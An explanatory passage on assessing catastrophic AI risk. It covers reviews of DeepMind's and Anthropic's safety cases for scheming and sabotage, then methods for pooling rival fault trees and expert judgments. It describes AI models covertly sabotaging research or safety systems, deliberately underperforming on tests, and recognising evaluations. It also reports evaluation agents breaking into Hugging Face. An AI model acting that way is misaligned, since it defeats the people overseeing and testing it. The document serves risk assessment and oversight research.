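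Rosenberg and colleagues then asked about a broader harm over a longer period: how likely AI was to cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low wellbeing within the next thousand years. The sceptics' median was 30% and the worried group's was 40%. The worried group's median was therefore a third higher than the sceptics', compared with more than 150 times as high on the first question. Many of the sceptics evidently accepted that AI could end very badly for humanity, but they expected this to take longer or to happen in a way that the first question left out.

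## What outside reviewers found in AI developers' safety cases

SaferAI's panel and Carlsmith's reviewers put numbers on steps that someone else had chosen. People who review a developer's safety case can also reject the steps, so their reviews can reveal disagreement about the structure as well as the numbers.

### Two conditions for severe harm

In 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for the AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that it could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing goals of its own). They argued that to do severe harm, a scheming model inside the company would need both situational awareness (knowing what it is and where it is running, and being able to use that knowledge) and stealth as good as that of the most capable people. Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on tests of both, and by this argument lacking either one would make it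 safe.

In a fault tree, the two abilities would meet at an AND gate and form the only minimal cut set. The type of gate can change the risk estimate considerably. Suppose the tests leave a 10% chance that the model has each ability. If severe harm requires both, and the test errors are independent, the chance that the model has the required abilities is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If either ability were enough, the chance would be 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%. Even with the AND gate, the chance could be as high as 10% if a single problem, such as the model deliberately underperforming, affected both sets of tests.

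Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined this argument using published documents. DeepMind clarified its main claim for them beforehand and could comment on a draft. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the work for three months, or roughly four person-months. They first read the case separately and wrote down their doubts. Together, these initial notes contained many of the later findings. Reviewers with more experience of AI and safety assurance spotted more of the problems at this stage.

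### The reviewers' own pathways

DeepMind had described three threats: sabotage of code, research and decisions. The reviewers drew up their own pathways to severe harm and worked out four in detail. The last column of the table compares each with DeepMind's definition of scheming.

| Pathway | Needs stealth? | Needs situational awareness? | Scheming? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened defences: a misaligned model damages safety systems, and a later model takes advantage | Generally not | Probably | Yes |
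| Over-reliance: staff hand over so much work to AI that they no longer understand their own systems | No | No | No |
| Direct action: a misaligned model causes the harm itself | Less than DeepMind assumed | Less than DeepMind assumed | Yes |
| Employee mistakes: someone gives a model too much access or too little supervision | No, but it would help | No, but it would help | Not necessarily |

Over-reliance and employee mistakes can cause harm through ordinary unreliability. In one of the reviewers' examples, an AI coding assistant changes some settings, a colleague approves the change, and a cloud service used by hospitals and airlines fails. This hazard is serious but does not contradict a claim about scheming.

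Severe harm from an ordinary accident would contradict the top claim in DeepMind's diagram, which is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The text of DeepMind's paper is narrower, repeatedly referring to severe harm "via scheming", and its abstract calls the models "almost certainly incapable" of it. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch in an appendix. They also understood that DeepMind had chosen the broad wording on purpose, because it assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. If so, ordinary accidents are a fair objection to the diagram. This part of the dispute is mostly about which harms the top claim covers, and DeepMind could answer the objection by adding "by scheming" to the claim, which is close to what the reviewers recommend.

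The other two pathways remain within DeepMind's narrower scope. The reviewers think the weakened defences pathway mostly doesn't require stealth, because AI systems produce more work than people can check. DeepMind could reply that a model whose sabotage goes unnoticed has been stealthy enough, in which case the disagreement is about how much skill a model needs to go unnoticed.

For direct action, the reviewers argue that the software around a model can supply part of what the model lacks. For instance, its instructions and stored notes may reveal where it is running. The AND gate still applies, but each of its inputs becomes an OR gate, because either the model or the surrounding software can provide the ability. This is the most damaging structural objection, since DeepMind mainly tested the model without that software.

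The reviewers' tree of pathways also has limits. The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the developer's natural bias, so they probably included some pathways that would never work. They rated plausibility in words, from "low" to "highly plausible", and gave no probabilities. After reading DeepMind's case, they brainstormed the pathways as a group, although they advise other reviewers to work individually first. Because all six reviewers worked on a single tree, we can't tell how much they would have differed.

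One of their examples of an employee's mistake is a test environment that gives an AI agent too much access. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. A list of pathways that leaves out harm during testing can therefore no longer be considered complete.

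### CrowdStrike and Knight Capital

DeepMind assumes that employees under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. It concludes that an AI system under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so, equal to that of the stealthiest employees. The reviewers answered with two accidents that required no stealth. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

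Whether they count as severe harm depends on the definition. A separate DeepMind paper describes severe harms as "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and leaves the exact threshold to society. Barrett and colleagues considered it impossible to review a claim with an undefined term, so they set their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They based it on a New York AI law and British government guidance.

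Knight Capital lost less than half of that amount, so it falls short of the reviewers' own threshold. Its losses were far above the $10 million threshold that Barrett and Bloomfield, two of the reviewers, used for their fictional robot maker. The CrowdStrike outage probably meets the reviewers' threshold. They put the losses in Britain alone at $2 billion or more, though the headline of the article they cite gives £2.3 billion as an upper figure. Under DeepMind's vaguer definition, a costly outage that engineers could repair might not count.

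Both cases were also accidents, whereas DeepMind argues that oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company. An accident can't directly refute that, but the CrowdStrike case shows that ordinary checks can miss a change that causes enormous damage, and a saboteur's change might face the same checks. DeepMind's premise therefore needs more support than the short analogy it offered.

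A third example, which the reviewers mention only in an appendix, fits better. In 2008 the French bank Société Générale lost about €4.9 billion after a trader hid his bets from his supervisors. He acted covertly and on purpose, and the loss was far above $1 billion. DeepMind could still argue that he was exceptionally good at hiding what he did, which its theory allows for.

### What the tests could support

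The reviewers also doubted how much DeepMind's tests could prove. Nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness were versions of one problem, in which the model has to notice that it can't finish a task without changing a configuration file, so Barrett and colleagues counted only about three distinct tests. They found moderate support for the claim that the model does badly at such tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks the abilities that would matter in real use. They did not put numbers on these judgments because they considered the necessary probabilities too subjective.

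DeepMind had already noted ten of the 20 defeaters in the reviewers' list, mostly those about the strength of human oversight and the quality of its tests. The reviewers raised all the objections to the scope of the top claim and to the need for situational awareness. People inside and outside the company seem to have agreed more about the weaknesses of the evidence than about those of the structure, even though the reviewers had read DeepMind's list first.

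The reviewers judged the case by the standard for deciding whether to deploy a system, but DeepMind may not have written it for that purpose. The document released with the model cites the case, but DeepMind's safety framework describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory. The reviewers could not tell whether the case had influenced the release. They praised DeepMind for publishing the case and setting out its argument unusually clearly, which also made it possible to find the gaps.

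### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, which serve much the same purpose as safety cases. It usually had more access than DeepMind's reviewers, including unpublished text and answers to its questions. In return, Anthropic could check the reviews before publication and, in some cases, block them. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have blocked this review but did not remove anything from it.

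METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers the models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic had listed nine pathways through which a model's sabotage could contribute to a catastrophe, such as poisoning the training data of later models. METR agreed that low risk on all nine meant low risk overall. METR mainly doubted whether Anthropic's tests would reveal misaligned goals that a model never mentioned in its written reasoning, which slightly lowered METR's confidence in the conclusion.

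METR's minor objections included a structural one, that Anthropic had concentrated on whether a model could spoil safety experiments and had paid too little attention to whether it could steer researchers in the wrong direction. METR's access also led Anthropic to revise its report. The company had first described the training pressure on the models' written reasoning as negligible, but when METR asked for details, it looked again and found that this might be wrong.

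Anthropic listed eight pathways for Claude Opus 4.6, leaving out leaks meant to damage the developer. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) also accepts this list. Leaks may add almost nothing to the risk, or they may fit under another heading, but METR's ratings don't show which. METR fully agreed with Anthropic about five of the pathways and mostly agreed about the other three. Those three all relied on the same assessment of the model's goals, which METR considered too insensitive because the model might recognise that it was being tested. This one weakness affected three pathways, like a common cause failure.

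METR also criticised the evidence about the model's abilities. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. Five had originally said this was likely or already possible, but changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR worried that the follow-up had put pressure on them. The final count of zero leaves out this initial disagreement, as the consensus values did in the bioterrorism model.

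METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because the public had used the model for weeks without a major incident. That record is good evidence against obvious faults but weak evidence about the risk of a rare catastrophe.

In May 2026, METR found a more important gap in Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research (METR, 2026). Anthropic had not accounted for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of later tests and because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated a key field.

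By August, Anthropic was reporting on partial acceleration too. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The public version of Anthropic's August report said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less certain, with a central estimate just below two and a higher figure described as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The two versions are consistent, but someone who read only the public one would not know how close the estimate was to two. METR's *Independent Assessment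 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative, so outsiders can't check most of the reasons for METR's conclusions.

METR agreed with Anthropic each time that the risk was low, so counting only its verdicts would show no disagreement. It objected mostly to the evidence, while DeepMind's reviewers also challenged the structure. One possible reason is that METR started from Anthropic's pathways, while DeepMind's reviewers drew their own. But Anthropic had also listed more pathways to begin with, which left reviewers less to add.

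Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats completeness as a claim in its own right, as Goemans and colleagues recommend. One of the eight main claims in its misalignment section is "Threat modeling is sufficient". The report covers this claim in about two of the nearly forty pages on those eight claims.

A complete list of pathways is not enough if a safeguard isn't running. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes Anthropic's August disclosure that its bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. The company downgraded its February verdict as a result. A reviewer would have had to check the system itself to discover that the filters were off.

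### Whether two reviewers would agree

Outside review is becoming more common. OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had introduced safety cases and now requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before release. If each safety case supports one of these decisions, its reviewers will at least know its purpose, unlike DeepMind's reviewers.

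Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have also agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may have to choose auditors before they know what those standards require. The auditors will also need time, as DeepMind's reviewers spent four person-months on a single case and completed only one round of criticism.

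No published study has had several teams independently review the same AI safety case. The nearest evidence is about the simpler task of judging which of two safety proposals is better. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) used 92 pairs of proposals labelled by experts, and estimated that people would match the experts' labels 77% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so this corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of about 0.54. If auditors agreed no better than that, a developer's result could depend on whom it hired. Auditors must also notice missing pathways, which is harder.

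The best AI model in the study matched the labels 60% of the time. With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed would do at least that well about 4% of the time. Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026). Two scored near chance and one below it. Anthropic's August report includes a review of its misalignment section by its own model, Claude. Such a review may be an easy way to catch errors, but these results give little reason to count it as an independent expert opinion.

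## Carrying structural disagreement into a risk estimate

When reviewers disagree about how an AI system could cause harm, a regulator may have to base one decision on several trees. Touzet and colleagues describe an arrangement in which regulators set limits on risk in advance and compare developers' estimates with them. Suppose the limit for a successful attack is 0.02 a year, and three experts submit trees A, B and C from the earlier comparison. Tree A has a total of 0.01, which meets the limit. Tree B adds a second route and comes to 0.049. In tree C the AI's help also weakens the defences, which gives 0.05. The regulator would approve the system based on tree A but reject it based on tree B or C.

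### Why averaging step by step fails

The regulator might average the experts' numbers for each step and then calculate a single total. All three put the chance of an attempt at 0.5 and the chance that the AI helps at 0.2. For the failure of the defences, two say 0.1 and one says 0.5, so the average is 0.233. Only tree B has a number for the second route, 0.08. If the regulator uses that number as it stands, the total is

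0.5 × (1 − (1 − 0.2 × 0.233) × (1 − 0.08)) ≈ 0.061

which is higher than any of the experts' own totals. Entering zero for the two experts who left the route out would lower the result to 0.036. But they may not have meant zero. They may never have thought of the route, or they may have counted it under another step.

Steps with the same name can also depend on different conditions. Suppose the regulator asks how often the defences fail against an attacker, without specifying which kind. Tree A's author answers 0.1. Tree C's author thinks a fifth of attackers have the AI's help, and that the defences fail half the time against them and a tenth of the time against the rest, and so answers 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18. The average is 0.14, and the chain then gives 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.14 = 0.014. The two experts' own totals average 0.03, more than twice as much. The results differ because the regulator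 asked about all attackers, when the chain should use the failure rate against those with the AI's help.

Averaging causes trouble even when experts answer identical questions, because it can introduce a dependence that none of them believes in. In the earlier example of a two-step attack, one expert gives each step a probability of 0.1, the other gives each step 0.5, and both think the steps are independent. Averaging their estimates gives 0.3 for each step and 0.13 for the whole attack, so the second step has a 43% chance once the first has succeeded, rather than 30%. The chance rises because success at the first step suggests that the more worried expert was right. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, doubt that a group must always preserve its members' judgments of independence. They think it more plausible to preserve only those that reflect how causes are connected,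 which are the ones a fault tree relies on.

Another option is to agree on a diagram first and average the numbers afterwards. *Counterfactually Fair Prediction Using Multiple Causal Models* (2018) describes this two-stage method and a theorem that no rule for choosing the diagram can have every property one would want. Majority voting on each link, for example, can produce a loop that no expert proposed and that a fault tree cannot contain. Suppose one expert thinks that an AI race causes weak regulation, which causes rapid progress. A second thinks that weak regulation causes rapid progress, which causes a race. A third thinks that rapid progress causes a race, which causes weak regulation. Each of the three links gets two votes out of three, so the combined diagram includes all of them and forms a loop.

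Bradley, Dietrich and List (2014), in *Aggregating Causal Judgments*, also reached a broadly negative result when deriving a group's causal judgments from its averaged probabilities. Pettigrew (2022) notes that far fewer methods exist for combining experts' probabilities when the experts consider different sets of statements than when they all consider the same ones. It is safer to calculate each tree's total separately and combine only the totals.

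### A weighted mixture of trees

If tree k has a total of Pₖ and a weight of wₖ, and the weights add up to 1, the combined estimate is

P = Σ wₖPₖ

With equal weights, the mean of trees A, B and C is 0.036, well above the limit of 0.02. If B and C share the remaining weight equally, A needs about 75% of the weight to bring the mean down to the limit. A regulator who finds tree A the most convincing and gives it 60% of the weight would still have to reject the system.

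The uncertainty around the mean has two parts:

Variance = Σ wₖVₖ + Σ wₖ(Pₖ − P)²

Vₖ is the variance within tree k, which comes from its author's doubts about the inputs. The second sum is the variance between trees. Suppose each author's total has a standard deviation of 0.01. The variance within trees is then 0.0001, the variance between them is about 0.00035, and disagreement about structure accounts for 78% of the overall variance. Research that removed all doubt about the inputs without changing the totals would reduce the overall standard deviation only from 0.021 to 0.019. The narrow error ranges in the early Ispra exercise probably covered only the variance within trees. A route that all three experts missed adds nothing to either variance.

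Keeping the trees separate also lets the regulator compare remedies. Removing all of the AI's help, which leaves a risk only in tree B, would lower the mean to 0.013, which meets the limit. Blocking tree B's second route instead would give probabilities of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.05, with a mean of 0.023, which exceeds the limit. Waiting times also have to be calculated from the separate trees. If the risk stays constant, the average wait for the first attack is 100, 20 and 20 years in the three trees, and the mean of these with equal weights is 47 years. Dividing 1 by the pooled probability gives only 27 years.

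A mixture of three trees assumes that only one of them is right, but B and C make different corrections to tree A, and both could be right. A tree with both the second route and the weakened defences has a total of 0.086, higher than any of the three. *Combining Experts' Causal Judgments* (2020) proposes a method that allows for this. The method gives each expert a probability of being right, merges compatible models and rules out incompatible combinations, which leaves a set of whole models, each with a probability. If the regulator thinks each correction has an even chance of being right, independently of the other, the four possible trees are equally likely and their mean total is 0.049. The drawback is that the number of combinations can double with every expert, so ten experts with compatible models would produce 1,024.

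### Which average to use

The weighted mixture is an arithmetic mean. The main alternative is the geometric mean of odds, where the odds of a probability p are p ÷ (1 − p). For three equally weighted trees, the analyst multiplies their odds, takes the cube root and converts the result back to a probability. The last column of the table shows the result of applying both rules to the lowest and highest answers from Carlsmith's reviewers, one in five million and 77%.

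| Rule | Trees A, B and C | Weight that tree A needs to meet the limit | Carlsmith's two extreme reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.036 | 75% | 38.5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.029 | 57% | 0.08% |

The arithmetic and geometric means give similar answers when experts roughly agree, but for Carlsmith's reviewers they differ by a factor of nearly 500. The arithmetic mean stays high if one expert is very worried. The geometric mean can become tiny if one expert is very confident of safety, and it is zero if any expert with nonzero weight answers zero.

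The arithmetic mean is the right choice when the trees are rival models, exactly one of which is correct, and each tree's weight is the probability that it is correct. Dietrich and List also accept it as a fair compromise between people, though not as the best use of their evidence. Under this rule, the group's probability for an event depends only on the members' probabilities for that event.

The geometric rule lacks this property when there are more than two outcomes. Suppose two experts both put the chance of harm at 20%. One gives a 70% chance that the defences stop an attack and a 10% chance that no attack occurs, while the other reverses these figures. Pooling all three outcomes geometrically raises the chance of harm to 27%, because the rule lowers the probabilities of the outcomes on which the experts disagree. Analysts can avoid this by pooling only the odds of the top event, as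 in the table.

The best argument for the geometric rule is that it gives the same result whether experts pool their probabilities before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose two experts give a claim probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, then see a test result that is nine times as likely if the claim is true. The geometric rule gives 0.9 in either order, while the arithmetic rule gives 0.9 if they pool first and 0.74 if they update first. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) lists this among the objections to arithmetic averaging. But the discrepancy disappears if the evidence also changes the weights. The second expert gave the test result a higher probability, so Bayes' rule moves the weights from 0.5 each to 0.18 and 0.82, and the average is again 0.9. The objection therefore applies more to averaging with fixed weights than to a mixture of models.

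According to *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (2022), the geometric rule also preserves factorisation, which means that if every expert considers the same steps and treats them as independent, they remain independent in the pooled opinion. This does not help with trees A and C, because their authors disagree about a dependence.

Dietrich and List recommend geometric pooling for experts who rely on shared information and multiplicative pooling for those with private information. Suppose two experts both start with an estimate of 1%, and each then sees separate confidential evidence that raises their own estimate to 5%. Any average of their estimates gives 5%. Multiplying the effects of the two pieces of evidence gives about 22%, which is correct if the pieces are independent. Most AI experts have read the same papers and evaluations, so multiplying their opinions would count much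 of the evidence twice.

### How earthquake analysts handle rival models

Since the 1980s, seismologists have used logic trees to combine rival models. A logic tree looks like an event tree, but its branches are competing assumptions about how the world works rather than things that might happen. Marzocchi, Taroni and Selva give an example for two Italian cities, Cosenza and Bologna, in *Accounting for Epistemic Uncertainty in PSHA* (probabilistic seismic hazard analysis). They pair each of five models of how often earthquakes occur with three equations for how strongly the ground shakes, which makes 15 final branches. Each final branch produces a complete estimate of the hazard, so analysts combine whole models rather than separate steps.

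*Toward a ground-motion logic tree for probabilistic seismic hazard assessment in Europe* (2012) describes how experts chose and weighted equations for predicting ground shaking. They agreed on most of the weights, and where they disagreed, they tested how much the different weights changed the result. The weights affected the estimated hazard less than the choice of equations did. This suggests that experts on AI risk should discuss which trees to include before they discuss the weights. The weights matter more for trees A, B and C than they did in the European assessment, because the limit lies between the trees' totals.

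According to the NRC, experts in earlier American studies interpreted the same data differently, which led to disagreement about how much shaking engineers should design for. The NRC, the US Department of Energy and EPRI therefore sponsored a seven-member Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), which published a procedure in 1997. Analysts have since used it in the United States, Canada, Switzerland, South Africa, Spain and Japan.

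In the version the NRC now recommends, a technical team first holds a workshop to help it collect all the data, models and methods that might matter. At a second workshop, supporters of rival models defend them against challenges. The team then builds its own logic tree and presents a draft at a third workshop. A separate panel reviews the work throughout and must approve it in writing at the end. Only the more demanding of the procedure's four levels include these workshops.

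The team aims to represent the centre, body and range of technically defensible interpretations, that is, a best estimate, the shape of the uncertainty around it, and its upper and lower limits. Weights apply to interpretations rather than to experts, so a model doesn't automatically gain weight with each expert who supports it. The procedure also assumes that experts will learn from one another, whereas traditional elicitation assumes that they already have their answers.

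The NRC tells teams to leave out models they consider indefensible instead of giving them a token weight. It also warns that the final range may be too narrow, partly because experts tend to stick to published models. No numerical test can show whether a team has captured the proper range, so the NRC relies on the quality of the process and the panel's approval. A panel with the same training as the team could overlook whatever the team left out and approve the range anyway. This would be a greater danger for AI risk, where there are fewer established models to collect.

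### Whether the weights are probabilities

The weighted mean is a true probability only if exactly one branch is correct and each branch's weight is the chance that it is the correct one. Bommer and Scherbaum (2008), in *The Use and Misuse of Logic Trees in Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, doubt that logic trees can meet the first condition in practice. The branches may overlap or all be wrong. Trees A, B and C have both problems, since B and C could each be partly right and all three could omit an important route.

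Marzocchi and colleagues illustrate the problem with biased coins. Tim has two coins, which land heads with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.4. Tom has three, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8. If someone randomly picks a boy and then one of his coins before every toss, heads will come up 54% of the time in the long run. But if the same unknown coin is used for every toss, the long-run figure will be 30%, 40%, 70% or 80%. Rival models of a hazard are like the second case, because the world does not switch between them from year to year. The mean of 0.036 for trees A, B and C is a reasonable basis for a bet about next year, but not a rate any of the experts expects to observe.

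Some seismologists therefore report the spread of the branches, while others insist on treating the mean as the hazard. A regulator's decision can depend on which view it adopts. With equal weights, two thirds of the weight is on trees that exceed the limit. If the regulator required 95% of the weight to be on trees that meet the limit, tree A would need a weight of 95% instead of 75%.

In *On the nature of logic trees in probabilistic seismic hazard assessment*, Musson (2012) replies that the objection holds only for people who think of a branch as "true". Others treat the weight as the probability that a model is the one analysts should use. This interpretation keeps the arithmetic valid but makes the weight harder to check, because analysts cannot learn from any future event which model they should have used. The meaning of the weights was still in dispute in 2023. In *Logic tree branches’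 weights in the probabilistic seismic hazard analysis*, Motaghed, Eftekhari and colleagues (2023) proposed settling it by combining two interpretations of probability.

Marzocchi and colleagues prefer to treat the branches as a sample of reasonable opinion and to estimate the wider distribution it came from. This requires an unbiased sample, which a panel of experts with similar training is unlikely to provide. They also want the weights to reflect how similar the models are. With equal weights, a fourth expert who submitted a copy of tree A would lower the mean from 0.036 to 0.030 without adding any information.

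### Giving more weight to better experts

Equal weights have the advantage that nobody has to judge the experts. Roger Cooke's Classical Model instead weights experts by their performance. Experts give ranges for calibration questions from their own field, whose answers they do not know but the analysts do or soon will. One score measures statistical accuracy, which is very low if, for example, seven out of ten true answers fall outside an expert's 90% ranges. Another score rewards narrow ranges. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and experts whose accuracy score is below a threshold get no weight.

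Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, compared the two approaches in 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, each with 4 to 21 experts. Performance weights scored better in 32 of them, but this test used the same questions that had set the weights. When Colson and Cooke set the weights with 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest, performance weights scored better in 26 of the 33 studies. This would happen by chance about once in a thousand times if the approaches were equally good.

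Earlier tests gave mixed results. Robert Clemen, who first raised the problem of testing on the same questions, removed one question at a time and found that performance weights did better in only 9 of 14 studies. Colson and Cooke argue that this method is unfair because removing a question that an expert answered well lowers the expert's weight just before the group is tested on that question.

The advantage in the newer test came from narrower ranges. On questions not used to set the weights, the performance-weighted groups had about three quarters of the statistical accuracy of the equally weighted ones but about twice the information, so the product of the two scores was roughly 1.5 times as high. Colson and Cooke consider the loss of accuracy small, because the accuracy scores of experts within one panel often differ by several orders of magnitude. But for a safety limit, a range that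 is too narrow is usually a worse mistake than one that is too wide, so a regulator could reasonably prefer equal weights. Neither result supports relying on one expert. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the individual experts in these studies were statistically accurate.

Performance weights could easily reverse the decision about trees A, B and C. Tree A's author would need a score about six times as high as each of the other two experts' scores to bring the mean below 0.02. In the 33 studies, the best expert's accuracy score was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's. The answers to a dozen calibration questions could therefore determine whether the system meets its limit, even though those questions test how well experts estimate quantities rather than how well they draw trees. An expert who knows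 how many ransomware attacks criminals carried out last year may still overlook a route to a new kind of attack. Analysts could test experts' ability to find such routes by asking them to draw trees for past incidents they have not heard of and checking whether each tree includes what happened.

Colson and Cooke also warn against averaging the ends of experts' ranges, a common shortcut. Suppose one expert puts a risk between 0.001 and 0.003 and another puts it between 0.03 and 0.05. The averaged range, 0.0155 to 0.0265, doesn't overlap with either expert's range. In 18 of the 33 studies, this method's results were too inaccurate to pass a standard statistical test.

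### A term for unlisted pathways

None of these weights can make up for a route that is missing from every tree. The leak term, which SaferAI's models set to zero, is meant to cover such routes. If its value is L and the unlisted routes are independent of the listed ones, then

P = 1 − (1 − P listed) × (1 − L)

Tree A meets the limit of 0.02 only if L is no more than about 0.01. To claim that it does, its author would have to believe that everything missing from the tree is, in total, no more likely than everything in it. Setting L to zero is the most optimistic choice.

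There is little evidence for choosing a better value. The nearest guide may be the 30% of non-negligible reactor precursors that the NRC's models missed. If 30% of the risk lay outside tree A, the total would be 0.01 ÷ 0.7, or 0.014, and the system would still pass. But the NRC figure is a share of events, which may differ from their share of the risk, and AI has no comparable record. Capture-recapture estimates the number of missing routes but not their likelihood. Experts would probably guess too low, as the students and mechanics did in the car experiment.

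Each tree in a mixture needs its own leak term, because longer trees leave less out. The analyst must also avoid counting a route twice, which would happen if the regulator raised tree A's leak term to account for the second route in tree B and then averaged the two trees.

A leak term shows a decision-maker that the listed routes are not the whole risk. However, it doesn't identify anything a developer could test or fix, and its value can decide the outcome even though no one can show that it is wrong.

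### Intervals and probability bounds

An analyst who can't defend an exact number can calculate the range consistent with the available information. Suppose the regulator accepts that a fifth of attackers get the AI's help and that the defences fail against a tenth of attackers, but doesn't know whether these are the same attackers. At one extreme, the defences fail only against attackers without help, and the chain in tree A has a probability of zero. At the other, every failure involves an attacker with help, and the probability is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The single figure of 0.01 came from assuming that the two events are independent.

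A range from 0 to 0.05 doesn't show whether the system meets a limit of 0.02, but a range entirely above or below the limit would. Suppose the regulator can't agree on weights for trees A, B and C but is sure that each deserves at least 20%. The weighted mean is then lowest, at 0.026, when tree A has 60%, and highest, at 0.042, when tree C has 60%. Even the lowest mean exceeds the limit, so the system fails under any weights that meet this condition, and the regulator doesn't have to agree on exact weights.

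*Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2025) includes imprecise probabilities of this kind among the main ways to combine opinions. A probability box extends the idea from a single number to a distribution, with a lower and an upper bound on the chance that the risk is below each possible value. In this example, between 20% and 60% of the weight is on trees that meet the limit.

Ranges show which conclusions depend on unsupported assumptions. But they don't show which values are more likely, so one implausible tree can make a range too wide to be useful. A range taken from the experts' totals can also be too narrow. Trees A, B and C give totals from 0.01 to 0.05, but a tree with the corrections from both B and C gives 0.086.

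### Belief and plausibility

A single probability can also hide how much evidence supports it. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, argues that experts on AI catastrophe should report the amount of evidence separately. He gives the example of a die with three visible sides, one with a star and two blank, and three unknown sides. Only one side in six definitely has a star, so the Belief in a star is 1/6. Four sides could have one, so its Plausibility is 4/6. Someone who judged by the visible sides alone would give a star a probability of 1/3.

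An expert divides a total of 1 among certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. Belief is the first number, and Plausibility is the first plus the third. Lohn calculates the probability as the first number divided by the sum of the first two, which leaves ignorance out. Tree A's 0.01 could therefore stand for [0.01, 0.99, 0] or for [0.001, 0.099, 0.9]. A regulator who saw only the probability would treat these cases alike, even though the Plausibility of an attack is 0.01 in the first and 0.901 in the second.

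The method can also change what a disagreement appears to be about. Lohn shows that two groups whose probabilities of catastrophe differ 250-fold could have the same Belief in it, 0.0005, and differ only in how much evidence they see against it. This is only a possibility, because nobody has asked the groups for these numbers.

Combining several experts' answers is harder. Suppose one expert is 15% certain that a catastrophe will happen and 85% certain that it won't, while another is 20% and 80% certain. Multiplying their certainties gives a total weight of 0.71 to the combinations in which they agree and 0.29 to those in which they conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, which gives a Belief and Plausibility of 0.042. Yager's rule treats the conflict as ignorance, which gives a Belief of 0.03 and a Plausibility of 0.32. Both rules assume that the experts have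 independent evidence. If they had read the same articles, Lohn would use geometric pooling, which gives about 0.17. He acknowledges that having several rules with "strange and varied outcomes" is an important shortcoming, and that experts would still be putting numbers on things nobody can measure. A high Plausibility is also a poor guide to priorities, because almost any unprecedented harm will have a high Plausibility.

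Lohn's questions may be more useful for individual branches than for the total. Tree A's author may have left out tree B's second route because they investigated it and ruled it out, or because they never thought of it. The tree looks the same in both cases. If the regulator asks how strong the evidence is for and against that route, an author who ruled it out would give an answer close to [0, 1, 0], and one who never thought of it would answer [0, 0, 1]. The second answer is a reason to investigate the route before anyone assigns tree A a weight.

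## Disagreement and confidence in a safety case

A safety case usually contains a claim about risk, for example that the chance of a successful attack this year is below 0.02. Readers also need to know how likely that claim is to be true. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) use a weather forecast to explain the difference between a claim and the confidence in it. A forecaster claims that it will be sunny all day. Such forecasts have come true 19 times out of 20, so the confidence in the claim is 95%.

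With equal weights on trees A, B and C, the pooled risk of an attack is 0.036. Confidence that the risk is below 0.02 is one third, because only tree A's total is below that limit. One figure can change without the other. For example, if tree C's total were 0.5 instead of 0.05, the pooled risk would rise to 0.19, but the confidence would still be one third.

### From confidence to a chance of harm

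Someone deciding whether to release a system needs a chance of harm, and confidence in a claim only partly determines it. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, worked out the worst case. Suppose an expert has confidence 1 − x that a system's failure probability is below y, and can say nothing more. At worst, the failure probability is y if the expert is right and 1 if the expert is wrong. Therefore

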